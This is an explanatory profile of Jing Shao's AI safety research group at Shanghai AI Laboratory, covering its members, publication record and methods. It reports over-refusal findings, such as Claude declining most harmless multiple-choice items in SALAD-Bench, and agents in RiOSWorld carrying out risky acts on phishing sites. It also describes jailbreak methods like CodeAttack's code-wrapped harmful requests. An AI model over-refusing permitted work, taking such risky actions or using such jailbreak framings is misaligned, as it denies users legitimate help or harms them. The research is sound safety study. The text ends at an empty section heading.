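# Jing Shao's AI safety research group at Shanghai AI Laboratory

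## Who is in the group and how it works

Jing Shao (邵婧) is a research scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory. She studies the safety of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), multimodal models, which also take in images or other media, and agents, which are language models that act in several steps through tools, a computer or a simulated body. She works with staff researchers and doctoral students, who are a group mainly in the sense that they keep publishing with her. They look for ways to make these models misbehave, measure how often it happens, and build training methods and filters against it. The group has no single official name. The Open Trust Lab website lists seven of its works from 2024, all co-authored by Shao, and the code for other papers is on GitHub under the names OpenSafetyLab, AI45Lab and AI4Good24.

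The laboratory opened in July 2020 with state backing and produces the InternLM language models and the InternVL models for images and text, according to labindex's directory entry *Yu Qiao (乔宇)*. Its director and chief scientist, Zhou Bowen, spent 14 years at IBM and then ran the cloud and AI business of the retailer JD.com, according to his Tsinghua University profile. In an interview for the news site The Paper, *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文* (Fan (范) and Jiang (江), 2026), Zhou said that young researchers in each field choose an academic committee from among themselves, and that the committee decides on research directions, resources and the evaluation of results. His account is consistent with Shao's group, where people a few years past their doctorates run most of the projects.

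### From crowd analysis to AI safety

Shao earned her doctorate in electronic engineering at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2016 under Xiaogang Wang. She also worked closely with Chen Change Loy and with the university's Multimedia Laboratory (MMLab), which Xiaoou Tang led. Her first papers were about how to recognise groups of people in video and describe what a crowded scene contains.

Tang also founded SenseTime, a Chinese computer vision company, and many of his laboratory's graduates went there. MMLab's undated *People / Alumni* list gives Shao's position as associate director at SenseTime. It also places four of the other eight doctoral students who entered MMLab in 2012 at the company. Dahua Lin, another MMLab graduate and a co-author of one of the group's benchmarks, has held a second appointment at Shanghai AI Laboratory since November 2021, according to SenseTime.

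In October 2025, her homepage listed three current roles: research scientist at the laboratory, adjunct doctoral supervisor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and co-principal investigator of S-Lab at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The biography is probably some years old, because it mentions "40+" peer-reviewed articles while the site's publications list has about 70 entries, including preprints. The two university titles may have changed.

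The same list shows that the turn to safety was gradual. From 2017 Shao and her co-authors worked on recognising pedestrians and vehicles across cameras, then on generating images and video. By 2020 they were building datasets for detecting forged faces and for face anti-spoofing, which means telling a live face from a photograph or a mask. These are security problems involving an attacker, and Shao still lists ForgeryNet, a 2021 forgery benchmark, among her safety evaluations. Around 2022 they also began working on text, with papers on extracting events from documents. In 2023 she and colleagues published two frameworks for testing multimodal models, and from 2024 most of the entries concern safety.

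### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text until it can plausibly continue almost any passage, a recipe for poison as readily as a recipe for soup. They then train it further on example conversations, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Some of the examples pair a dangerous request with a refusal, and training on them adjusts the model's parameters to make such refusals more likely. In another common step, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

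None of this removes the harmful knowledge or installs a rule. The model learns a tendency to refuse from examples, and that tendency can fail on inputs that look different from them. A jailbreak is an input that exploits this to get help that safety training was meant to make the model refuse. In *CodeAttack*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) rewrote harmful requests as unfinished computer programs for the model to complete. Safety training had mostly used ordinary language, and the rewritten requests got past it more than 80% of the time on every model they tried.

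That figure is an attack success rate, the most common measure in the group's papers:

attack success rate = harmful requests the model fulfils ÷ harmful requests tried

Calculating the rate requires deciding whether each answer really gave harmful help. Since there may be thousands of answers, researchers usually leave the scoring to another language model. A stricter judge counts more answers as harmful and so raises the rate, which means that rates from papers with different requests and different judges are not directly comparable. Reductions are also hard to interpret without the starting rate, because a defence that cuts the rate "by half" may have brought it from 80% to 40% or from 4% to 2%.

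A guard model is a separate model that checks whether a request, an answer or an agent's action is safe. It can block what the chatbot's own training let through, or serve as the judge in an experiment. Guard models sometimes miss harm, and they sometimes block harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. The second mistake is called over-refusal. Chatbots make it too, and making them harder to jailbreak usually makes it more common.

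### The main collaborators

Lijun Li has been a researcher at the laboratory since 2023 and works in its Beijing office. Li previously worked at Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, and before that at Tencent and Baidu. Before working on chatbots, Li studied attacks on image classifiers and co-wrote a 2019 paper with Yandong Li and others on how to fool them without access to their internals. At the laboratory, Li has led work on jailbreaks, guard models and the safety of multimodal models. This work includes SALAD-Bench, a large set of safety test questions with its own judge model.

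Dongrui Liu joined in April 2024, a month after finishing a doctorate at Shanghai Jiao Tong University under Quanshi Zhang. Liu's doctoral papers were about what neural networks learn and which concepts are hard for them to learn. Liu continued to study the inside of models in the group's interpretability work, such as REEF, a method for telling whether one model derives from another. Since 2025, much of Liu's work has been on agents.

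Yu Qiao is the senior figure in the early papers. He was a postdoctoral fellow at MMLab in 2006 and 2007, well before Shao was there, later directed the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and is now a lead scientist at the laboratory, according to labindex.

Qibing Ren is a doctoral candidate at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, advised by Lizhuang Ma rather than Shao. Ren lists research stays at Shanghai AI Laboratory, MiniMax, Tencent and ByteDance. Ren is first author of two of the group's best-known jailbreak papers and led the section on colluding agents in the laboratory's 2025 frontier risk report.

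Chen Qian writes mostly with Liu, on how properties such as privacy awareness and fairness appear in a model's internal activations. Yong Liu co-authored most of that work. Zhelun Shi was first or joint first author of several benchmarks for multimodal models between 2023 and 2025. Lu Sheng, who has published with Shao since 2017, co-authored all of them. Such pairings often reflect supervision, but co-authorship does not establish it, nor does it show that either Qian or Shi is Shao's student.

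Two papers from the circle have won outstanding paper awards at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main conference on language processing. PsySafe, a study of how "dark" personality traits spread trouble among cooperating agents, won in 2024. Zaibin Zhang was its first author, and Li and Qiao were among the co-authors. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, Ren's study of multi-turn jailbreaks with Liu, Qiao and Ma, won in 2025. Ren says that year's award went to the top 0.3% of papers.

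### How students come in

People who are at the laboratory for a limited time do much of the hands-on work. Shao advertises for full-time researchers and interns and looks for prospective master's and doctoral students. Li and Liu recruit for their own projects on similar terms, and Liu names Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Fudan University as partners for joint doctorates. Outside the group, Wang, a laboratory researcher who works on self-evolving agents, also offers internships and places for "co-trained doctoral students".

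In a joint doctorate, the university enrols the student and confers the degree, but the student does much of the research at the laboratory. An intern stays enrolled elsewhere and joins the laboratory for a project or two. In both cases, a first author's official supervisor may be a professor who is listed late among the authors or not at all, while someone else supervises the daily work. Shao's adjunct post at Shanghai Jiao Tong University gives her a formal way to supervise students there. Temporary members can have major roles. Zhou told Fan and Jiang about a doctoral student whose proposal the laboratory accepted, and who then led a larger team than some senior researchers had.

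### The publication record

The ACL Anthology is an online archive of papers from language-processing conferences. As of 23 November 2026, Jing Shao's author page there listed 31 papers from 2024 to 2026 and four from 2022 on events and inference in text.

| Year | Papers | With Liu | With Li | With neither | With Qiao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2025 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
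| 2026 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 14 | 11 | 6 | 6 |

None of the 31 papers lists both Li and Liu as authors. Probably each runs a separate line of projects with its own students, and Shao oversees both. Shao is the last author on 24 of the papers, a position that in this field normally goes to the senior researcher behind the work. The 25 papers with Li or Liu have 21 different first authors, about what one would expect from a group that relies on interns and joint doctoral students.

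The two lines overlap. Xuhao Hu worked on SALAD-Bench with Li and then on two papers with Liu, and Qian has four papers with Liu and one with Li. Both lines also contributed to SafeWork-R1, a multimodal reasoning model that the laboratory built to illustrate its AI-45° Law, the principle that safety and capability should advance at the same pace. Li co-led it, Liu also counts it as a project, and in *About Me*, Hu reports working on its multimodal reward model. The byline on the SafeWork-R1 report is the laboratory's Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI, which Tsinghua University also credits with the 2025 frontier risk report. Both reports drew on far more people than are in Shao's group.

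By 2026 the two lines were also converging on the same problems. One produced ToolSafe, with Li, and the other produced StepGuard, with Liu. Both are guard models that check each step of an agent's tool use before the agent takes it. Seven of the 15 Anthology papers from 2026 are about agents, compared with none of the ten from 2025. A few of the newer papers aim to improve ability more than safety. SkillMe, for example, helps agents reuse what they learned on recurring office tasks.

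Qiao's column falls from five papers to none, and Liu has begun to move up. Liu is last author and Shao second to last on two 2026 papers, StepGuard and ReasonAny. Xia Hu is last author on several of the group's agent papers outside the Anthology, but is not an author on any of the 31. The senior end of the group is changing, though author order alone cannot show who decides what.

The Anthology also omits the machine learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML and the vision conference CVPR, where the group published its test of computer-using agents, its benchmark for image generators and REEF. Shi therefore has no paper among the 31. The count understates Liu's line of work most, since Liu and Shao had at least four joint papers at ICLR in 2026 alone. *Projects*, Shao's own selection, gives a different picture, with 19 works sorted into attack (4), evaluation (8), frontier AI risk analysis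 (5) and risk mitigation (2). But it stops at 2025, so it misses the series of guard models and other defences that followed.

Some of the papers Shao co-wrote come from outside the group. Two of the six papers from 2024, a survey of chatbot safety and a method for training on several preferences at once, come from researchers around Chao Yang. Yang, a former postdoctoral fellow under Qiao, leads a separate group at the laboratory on large-model safety and decision-making. Chaochao Lu, another MMLab graduate, was the laboratory's "Lead of Safe AI" in April 2025, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Chaochao LU* (2025). Lu and Yan Teng, who works on safety evaluation, co-wrote a 2024 assessment of multimodal models with Shao, Li, Qiao, Qian, Ren, Shi and 28 others.

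Similar names can also cause confusion. Another Jing Shao, a graduate student at Northeastern University, also works on the safety of multimodal models. The Chen Qian in MMLab's alumni list is an executive research director at SenseTime and apparently not the same person as the group's Chen Qian. One of Liu's 2025 papers lists a "Qian Chen", which is a different name. The most reliable check is to look at the coauthors. A paper that lists Liu, Li or Ren, with Shao near the end, is very probably from this group.

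## Benchmarks, jailbreak studies and multimodal alignment

A model learns to refuse from examples, so it may reliably refuse one kind of harmful request but answer another. Finding these gaps takes a large and varied set of questions. By early 2024, many existing sets had also become too easy, and modern chatbots answered some of them safely about 99% of the time. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) designed *SALAD-Bench* to be broader and harder, and included a judge model to score the answers cheaply.

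### SALAD-Bench

Li and colleagues sorted harms into three levels. The top level has six domains: toxic or unfair content, misinformation, leaks of private or dangerous information, malicious use, harm to people's autonomy, and socioeconomic harm. The domains divide into 16 tasks, and the tasks into 66 categories. Malicious use, for example, contains fraud, defamation, security threats, illegal activities and influence operations. Every category has more than 200 questions, so a bad result in one category is visible even when the overall score is good.

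The researchers took some of the questions from public datasets and generated others with a version of GPT-3.5 they had fine-tuned for the purpose. They removed near-duplicates and used a scoring model to discard questions that were not harmful. Three language models then sorted the rest into categories, and the researchers kept a label only if all three agreed. In a random sample, 94.3% of these labels matched human labels.

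The base set has about 21,000 questions. Li and colleagues also made 5,000 "attack-enhanced" questions, which combine a base question with a known jailbreak, and 200 questions for testing attacks that are unusually hard to jailbreak. Another 4,000 questions are multiple-choice, and the model must pick out the safe or the unsafe answers.

The table gives some of the safety rates (100% minus the attack success rate). These rates are historical, because the developers have long since replaced all of these models.

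| Model | Base questions | Attack-enhanced questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 99.77% | 88.02% |
| Llama-2-13B | 96.81% | 65.72% |
| Qwen-72B | 94.40% | 6.94% |
| GPT-4 | 93.49% | 80.28% |
| Gemini Pro | 88.32% | 19.98% |

The base questions were fairly easy for all five of these models but not for some weaker ones. Vicuna-7B, an open model, answered them safely only 44.46% of the time. The five models' scores differed sharply on the attack-enhanced questions, partly because of how those questions were chosen. The researchers tried about 240,000 candidates on a range of models and kept the 5,000 that drew the most unsafe answers. Qwen-72B's 6.94% is therefore its score on especially effective attacks, and an ordinary jailbreak would have failed more often than that figure suggests.

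The multiple-choice questions exposed over-refusal. Claude, the safest model in the table, got 22.23% of them right because it declined to answer 61.87%, even though recognising an unsafe answer is harmless. GPT-4 declined none and scored 88.96%.

Li and colleagues expected their taxonomy to become outdated as new threats appeared, and suggested updating it and the questions regularly. The group later used the judge model to sort training data for a 2024 image safety project, and drew on the taxonomy for a later image benchmark, revised in 2025. These uses by people close to the project give little indication of how many outsiders still rely on the judge model or the taxonomy in 2026.

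### MD-Judge and the trouble with model judges

The judge, MD-Judge, is a guard model fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, a small open language model. It uses a list of harm domains to classify the answer to a question as safe or unsafe. Its training data included many questions containing jailbreaks, because earlier guard models performed poorly on them. GPT-4 supplied the safety labels for these examples.

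Li and colleagues compared judges by their F1 score. This combines precision, the share of flagged answers that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On attack-enhanced questions, MD-Judge scored 0.873, compared with 0.827 for GPT-4 and 0.085 for Llama Guard, Meta's guard model. On unfamiliar material from HarmBench, another team's benchmark, MD-Judge was right 83.72% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4 at 84.46%.

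Errors of that size matter most when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are harmful, and a judge catches 90% of those but flags 5% of the safe ones. The measured rate will be 0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98%, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Judge errors could easily produce a one-point gap between two models on the base set, like the one between GPT-4 and Qwen-72B, but not a 73-point gap on the attacked set.

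Li and colleagues acknowledged that their results were only as precise as MD-Judge, and later work gives more reason for caution. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark for safety judges, cites an audit against 6,642 human-verified labels in which the judges did substantially worse on ambiguous cases and unfamiliar kinds of data. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six judge models and found that the pattern of disagreement changed with the criterion and the type of harm, which would be hard to correct for with a single adjustment.

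*aipsy-judge* (2026) found that none of three frontier models was reliable enough to grade the safety of mental health conversations on its own. Its solution, like MD-Judge, is a small open model trained only to grade safety, but with training labels corrected using a psychologist's ratings. This seems better than relying on GPT-4's labels, because a judge trained on them is likely to inherit some of GPT-4's mistakes.

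### Two gaps in safety training

A fixed set of questions covers only the forms of request its makers anticipated. Two studies led by Ren examined how models respond to requests in forms that safety training doesn't cover. *CodeAttack* found that models refused harmful requests less reliably when the requests were written as code, and that refusals became less reliable the further the input was from ordinary language.

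Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, found a similar gap for conversations that look harmless but relate to a harmful subject. Safety training on such conversations made models considerably more robust but somewhat less useful. The group later tried to avoid this loss of usefulness with a defence called X-Boundary.

### Adding images

Images create another safety gap, because developers often add vision to a language model after its safety training. The group's first large test of multimodal values was Ch3Ef, which Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented in *Assessment of Multimodal Large Language Models in Alignment with Human Values*. It has 1,002 questions with images, divided into 46 tasks under three headings. Helpful tasks include reading documents and planning for a robot. Honest tasks test whether a model admits uncertainty and corrects a user's mistake,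 and harmless tasks cover discrimination, privacy and illegal activity.

People did more of the work here than in SALAD-Bench. GPT-4V drafted the questions and annotators rewrote them. The annotators then collected answers from several models, ranked them, and edited them into options of similar length. For open models, the researchers calculated which option the model assigned the highest probability and marked it right or wrong, so they didn't need a judge. They graded GPT-4V and Gemini Pro by hand.

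GPT-4V scored above 90 on honesty and harmlessness but only a little over 60 on helpfulness, partly because it declined some reasonable requests. The open models scored between 3 and 24 on harmlessness. Picking at random among three options would score about 33, so these models favoured the wrong answers. Shi and colleagues noted, however, that preferring one of a few supplied answers is different from writing it unprompted.

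*SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a training dataset of 100,788 examples, each with an image, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The researchers searched a public image collection for pictures matching 53 kinds of harm, and had Gemini write one easy question, one harder question and one statement for each picture. Twelve models supplied answers. MD-Judge sorted the answers by safety, the researchers drew two from different safety groups, and GPT-4V judged which was better on harmlessness and helpfulness. GPT-4V compared each pair twice, with the order swapped, to offset any bias towards the answer that came first.

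They used the data to train LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by two methods. PPO is reinforcement learning in which a second model scores the answers. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, without using a second model to score them. With either method, the share of unsafe answers on the project's own test fell from 44.15% to zero. On MM-SafetyBench, an outside test, the average attack success rate fell from 20.54% to 0.6% or less.

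Training on more examples and more varied answers made the model safer. With DPO, 1,000 examples reduced the unsafe rate only to 26.04%, while 10,000 reduced it to 0.38%, and helpfulness scores tended to rise as well. A model trained only on answers from the three safest models still complied with 65.38% of requests in one attack test, compared with 6.54% when the answers came from all twelve models. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a model needs bad answers in its training data to learn what to avoid.

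The zero is somewhat suspect because MD-Judge both helped select the training answers and scored the result. A model could have learned to produce answers that MD-Judge favors, along with real safety. MD-Judge also reads only text, so its scores didn't take the images into account. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT's judgments agreed with people's 91% to 100% of the time, but they didn't run that check on MD-Judge. The outside tests are better evidence that the training worked, at least on the kinds of questions in use at the time.

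### VLSBench and the leaking question

Those kinds of question had a flaw, which was that the text alone could reveal the danger. If a user shows a model a photograph of biscuits topped with peanuts and asks, "Are these peanut biscuits a good present for my friend with a peanut allergy?", the model can answer correctly without looking at the photograph. If the user instead asks, "Are these biscuits a good present for my friend with a peanut allergy?", the model has to look at it, because the photograph and the question are each harmless alone and dangerous only in combination.

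In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the term visual safety information leakage for cases where a safety judge rates an image and its text unsafe together and also rates the text unsafe alone. They checked four popular datasets with a version of Llama Guard that can process images. In SafeBench, it rated 54.80% of the image-text pairs unsafe, and 54.40% unsafe from the text alone. The difference was less than one percentage point in all four datasets. They also found leakage in the group's own Ch3Ef, where a question paired with a picture of a firearm already mentioned illegal purposes.

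VLSBench contains 2,241 pairs without this leak, in six categories and 19 subcategories. Language models first wrote harmful questions, some about existing photographs and some about image descriptions. GPT-4o then rewrote the questions to remove what the picture would show, and an image generator drew any missing pictures. GPT-4o filtered out pairs that were mismatched or safe, and the researchers reviewed the rest by hand. An answer counts as safe if it refuses or gives a suitable warning. GPT-4o gave safe answers on 21.43% of the pairs and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 49.78%.

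On VLSBench, fine-tuning on image-text pairs worked better than fine-tuning on text alone for all three models that Hu and colleagues compared. Earlier results had suggested that developers could make a multimodal model safe by training it only on text, which is much cheaper. On the leaky datasets, text training did about as well as training with images. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, scored 96.40% on SafeBench after fine-tuning on text and 96.60% after DPO with images.

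| Model | No extra training | Text-only fine-tuning | Image-text fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.60% | 13.99% | 21.26% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 8.65% | 14.71% | 28.03% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.77% | 67.42% | 78.39% |

Preference training on SPA-VL data had seemed to solve the problem a few months earlier, but LLaVA-1.5-7B trained this way scored 27.01% with DPO and 35.47% with PPO. These scores were better than those from fine-tuning on pairs, but far below the near-perfect scores on older tests. The older tests became outdated quickly because the models improved and because the questions had never measured quite what people thought.

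Still, the case for training with images is less clear than the averages suggest. For Qwen2-VL-7B, training on text alone produced most of the gain. A simple safety instruction in the prompt raised LLaVA-1.5-7B to 44.5% on a subset of 500 pairs, more than any training method achieved on the full set. Perhaps these models can often recognize the danger but don't check for it unless instructed to. Since every pair in VLSBench is meant to be unsafe, a model that attached a warning to everything would get a perfect score, so the benchmark needs a companion test for over-refusal.

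GPT-4o also wrote, filtered and answered questions, and graded the answers. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) found that judges with access to the image generally matched human ratings better than text-only judges, which supports the choice of a judge with image access. But GPT-4o gave its most lenient ratings to GPT-5, a model from its own family, and a Gemini 3 judge rated every model too favourably. The study concluded that model judges still cannot replace people.

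*UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that both understand and generate images, reports more encouraging results. The average of three judges' scores had a correlation of 0.962 with human ratings, and each judge alone ranked the models in much the same order. The two results are compatible because UniSAFE's correlation is between averages over many answers, and a judge that overrates every model by the same amount can still correlate perfectly with human ratings. VLSBench's comparisons between training methods are therefore probably more reliable than its exact percentages.

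### Agents at a computer and in the home

*Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) points out that a judge's blind spots are also hard to find, because the judge is itself a black box. For agents, a program can instead check the effects of their actions, such as whether a file is gone or a stove is still on.

Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) wrote 492 risky tasks for *RiOSWorld*, which tests agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. (The Shao in that byline is Shuai Shao, a student.) The agents work inside a virtual machine with a real internet connection. In 254 tasks the danger comes from the surroundings, such as a phishing website or a pop-up. In the other 238 it comes from the user, who might ask for misinformation or have the agent upload code containing a password. Designing and checking the tasks took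 about 1,440 hours. The students also contributed their own resources because laboratory funding was limited.

For each task, a language model judged from the agent's reasoning and actions whether the agent had intended something risky. Hand-written rules separately checked whether the risky outcome had occurred. A trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps on a task, counted as unsafe if any step was unsafe. Across ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agents showed risky intentions in 84.93% of trajectories and completed the risky act in 59.64%.

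Phishing websites had the highest intention rate, at 99.2%, and 83.7% of those trajectories ended in the risky outcome. Agents usually continued despite the browser's "Not secure" notice. With fake login pages, intention was 84.9% but completion was only 20.5%. Part of that difference is probably due to the agents' clumsiness, so a more skilful agent with no better judgment could score worse.

Some of the intention scores look unreliable. For pop-ups, the judge found risky intentions in 90.3% of trajectories, yet Yang and colleagues report that agents typically tried to close the pop-up and often missed the button, which sounds more like inaccurate clicking than risky intent. The completion figure is more reliable, but it doesn't estimate everyday risk, because the researchers dropped most tasks that rarely triggered the danger and made the danger easier to trigger in some of the others.

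*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on program checks. It puts a model in charge of a simulated household robot in 161 scenarios with 388 safety risks. Some risks appear only as the robot works, such as when it opens a cupboard and finds that the plate it needs is dirty. The order of the robot's actions also matters. If it puts an apple on the plate before wiping the plate, the scene still looks clean at the end, so a final inspection would miss the mistake.

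Each risk has a trigger and a condition. For about a quarter of the risks, the simulator checks the condition before the risky step, such as whether the plate is clean before the robot puts the apple on it. For the rest, it checks whether the robot deals with the danger afterwards, such as by turning off the stove. A run counts as a safe success only if the robot finishes the task and meets the condition for every risk it triggered.

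With a general reminder to consider hazards, GPT-4o finished 81.3% of tasks but only 33.8% safely. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of safe completion, finishing 78.8% of tasks and 42.5% safely. Lu and colleagues then told the models to list the risks before planning. On average, the share of safety conditions met rose by 9.3 percentage points, but the share of tasks finished fell by 9.4 points. The drop in tasks finished varied a great deal between models. GPT-4o fell to 53.8%, with no gain in tasks finished safely, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by less than four points and finished 52.5% of tasks safely.

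When the researchers instead gave the models the exact safety conditions, GPT-4o met 91.2% of them, and the share of tasks it completed safely doubled to 67.5%. Lu and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty is noticing a danger, since the stronger models could usually plan around one once they knew about it. Drawing boxes around the visible objects also raised models' scores for naming risks in advance by an average of 13.5 points. The simulated homes contain no people, and only the robot moves anything, so the tests leave out harder cases such as a child reaching for the stove.

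## Interpretability and the defences built on it

Benchmarks measure how often a model fails but don't explain much about why. Liu and Qian have looked for reasons in the numbers a language model computes as it reads. Their findings led to two defences and a method for recognising copied models. Liu also co-led work on the group's guard models for agents.

### Representations, probes and steering vectors

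A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. These vectors, called activations, are the model's internal representation of the text. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely has an obvious meaning, but similar texts tend to have similar vectors.

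A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a concept, such as truth, from these vectors. Researchers feed the model true and false statements, save the vector for the last token of each, and fit weights that separate the two groups:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the numbers in the vector, the w's are the fitted weights and b is a constant. A positive score means "true" and a negative one "false". The researchers then test the probe on new statements. If half of these are true, guessing would get 50% right, so a much higher accuracy means that the vectors contain information about truth, or about something that accompanies truth in those statements.

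A good probe doesn't show that the model uses this information when it answers. To test that, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the answers change. One way is to add a steering vector, which is the difference between the average vectors of the two groups:

v = average(true) − average(false)

new representation = old representation + α × v

The number α sets how hard to push.

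### Concepts that appear during pre-training

Most probing studies examine finished models. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined 360 copies of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model, saved during pre-training, the long first stage of training on ordinary text. Amber's developers had released all of these copies, which are called checkpoints.

The researchers used probes to test five dimensions of trustworthiness: reliability, toxicity, privacy, stereotypes and robustness. The reliability probes had to tell true answers from false ones, and the toxicity probes had to tell hateful statements about minorities from harmless ones. The robustness probes only had to detect sentences in which 5% of the letters had the wrong case, which is a narrow test of robustness. Each dimension needed 11,520 probes, one for each of the 32 layers in each checkpoint.

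Accuracy rose early in pre-training, then fluctuated, and was highest in the middle layers. Amber's representations therefore separated these concepts long before any alignment training.

Qian and colleagues then took a steering vector for truth from the checkpoint halfway through pre-training and added it to AmberChat, the finished chat model. The share of truthful answers on a standard test rose from 39% to 73%. Fine-tuning all of AmberChat's parameters on correct answers raised it only to 42%. But steering also lowered AmberChat's score on a general knowledge test, from 36.6% to 33.6%, and its fairness score. In a separate experiment on toxicity, steering too strongly made the model repeat itself or write gibberish.

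This is causal evidence that the vector affects answers, but weaker evidence that pre-training checkpoints are especially useful, since a vector from AmberChat itself raised truthfulness to 70%.

The study's last finding concerns mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Early in pre-training, in a phase the researchers call fitting, a layer's representation gained information about both the input text and its label, such as "true" or "toxic". In the much longer compression phase that followed, information about the input fell while information about the label kept rising, as if the model were discarding irrelevant detail. Earlier researchers had reported the same two phases in conventional neural networks.

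This last result is only a correlation, because the researchers did not test whether the concepts would still form if the compression were prevented. Mutual information is hard to calculate for long vectors, so they used a substitute called HSIC, which measures statistical dependence. Nearly all the results come from Amber, with a few from OLMo, a second model of the same size.

### REEF: recognising a copied model

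HSIC is also the basis of *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a test of whether one model derives from another. Some developers have presented a modified version of someone else's model as their own. Comparing the two models' weights can expose this, but heavy retraining changes the weights a great deal, so *REEF* compares the models' representations instead.

They give both models the same texts, usually 200 questions with answers, and record one vector per text from a chosen layer. They then calculate centered kernel alignment (CKA):

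CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) ÷ √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y))

HSIC(X, Y) = trace(K_X H K_Y H) ÷ (m − 1)²

X and Y hold the two models' vectors, with one row for each of the m texts. K_X is a table of the similarity between each pair of texts' vectors in the first model, and K_Y is the same table for the second. In the simplest version, which REEF uses, similarity is the dot product, the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. H subtracts the averages. CKA is therefore high when the same texts have similar vectors in both models, even if one model's vectors have more entries than the other's.

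Suppose there are three texts and the vectors are very short:

| Model | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Suspect A | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Suspect B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The averages are already zero, so H changes nothing, and the (m − 1)² cancels out. Each comparison multiplies matching entries of two similarity tables and adds the products. This sum is 4 for the original with itself, 64 for suspect A with itself, and 16 for the original with A. Their CKA is 16 ÷ √(4 × 64) = 1, a perfect match, although A uses two numbers per text and larger values. For suspect B, the sum is 4 with itself and 1 with the original, so its CKA is 1 ÷ √(4 × 4) = 0.25.

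Real models gave similar contrasts. Models derived from Llama-2-7B had an average similarity of 0.96 to it, compared with 0.24 for unrelated models. The high scores survived most modifications:

| Modification | REEF score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on up to 700 billion tokens | 0.995–0.999 |
| Pruning (removing parts of the model) | 0.928–0.999 |
| Averaging the weights of three models | 0.937–0.964 |
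| Training one model on the outputs of three | 0.620–0.9996 |
| Reordering or rescaling the vectors | 1 |

The last row follows from a theorem, because neither change affects CKA. For the model with the most fine-tuning, a direct comparison of weights gave only 0.01. The scores for another merged model, FuseChat, match those of three pruned models to four decimal places. This looks like a copying error, so the table leaves out FuseChat's scores.

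A high CKA score is a correlation and is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models came first or whether both derive from a third. But a shared architecture alone doesn't explain the high scores, since models with Llama's architecture and different training data scored low.

*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) proposes a different fingerprint and re-runs REEF on the harder task of picking each suspect model's parent from a list that includes close relatives. REEF ranked the right parent first for 15 of 22 suspects and in the top three for 21. It seems better at finding the right family than the exact parent.

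### SPIN: switching off shared weights

The steering vector that made AmberChat more truthful also lowered its fairness score. In *The Tug of War Within*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a similar conflict in fine-tuning. Teaching a model to protect private information made it worse at avoiding unfair content, and adding an equal amount of fairness data did not solve the problem. Fine-tuning all of Qwen2-7B-Instruct's parameters raised its privacy score from 74.1% to 79.0% but lowered its fairness score from 66.8% to 54.2%.

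Their explanation was that some parts of the model serve both purposes, so that training for one disturbs the other. SPIN finds these shared "neurons", by which the researchers mean individual weights, and sets them to zero. It first estimates how much each weight matters to a set of example answers:

importance = average of |weight × gradient|

The gradient is the rate at which the model's error changes as a weight changes, so multiplying the weight by its gradient approximates the effect of removing it. SPIN ranks the weights by this product, once using fairness examples and once using privacy examples. It selects the few weights near the top of both rankings, except those that also matter for general ability. The model needs no further training.

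With SPIN, Qwen2-7B-Instruct's fairness score rose by 8.1 percentage points to 75.0%, and its privacy score rose by 10.4 points to 84.5%. The paper's figures of 12.2% and 14.0% are relative gains. Both scores also rose in the three other models tested, although Mistral's fairness score rose by only 1.1 points. General ability barely changed.

Setting weights to zero tests their effect directly, and zeroing random weights didn't help, so the choice of weights clearly matters. It is less certain why zeroing the chosen weights helps. The importance score doesn't show whether a weight makes answers better or worse, and one might expect removing weights that matter for fairness to make fairness worse. SPIN did reduce the statistical dependence between fairness and privacy representations, as Qian and colleagues predicted, but they did not show that this caused the better answers.

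The scores also depend on two of the group's own tools, the SALAD-Bench questions and the MD-Judge model. After SPIN, the models used phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often, so some of the improvement may come from extra caution, which could include over-refusal.

### X-Boundary: fewer needless refusals

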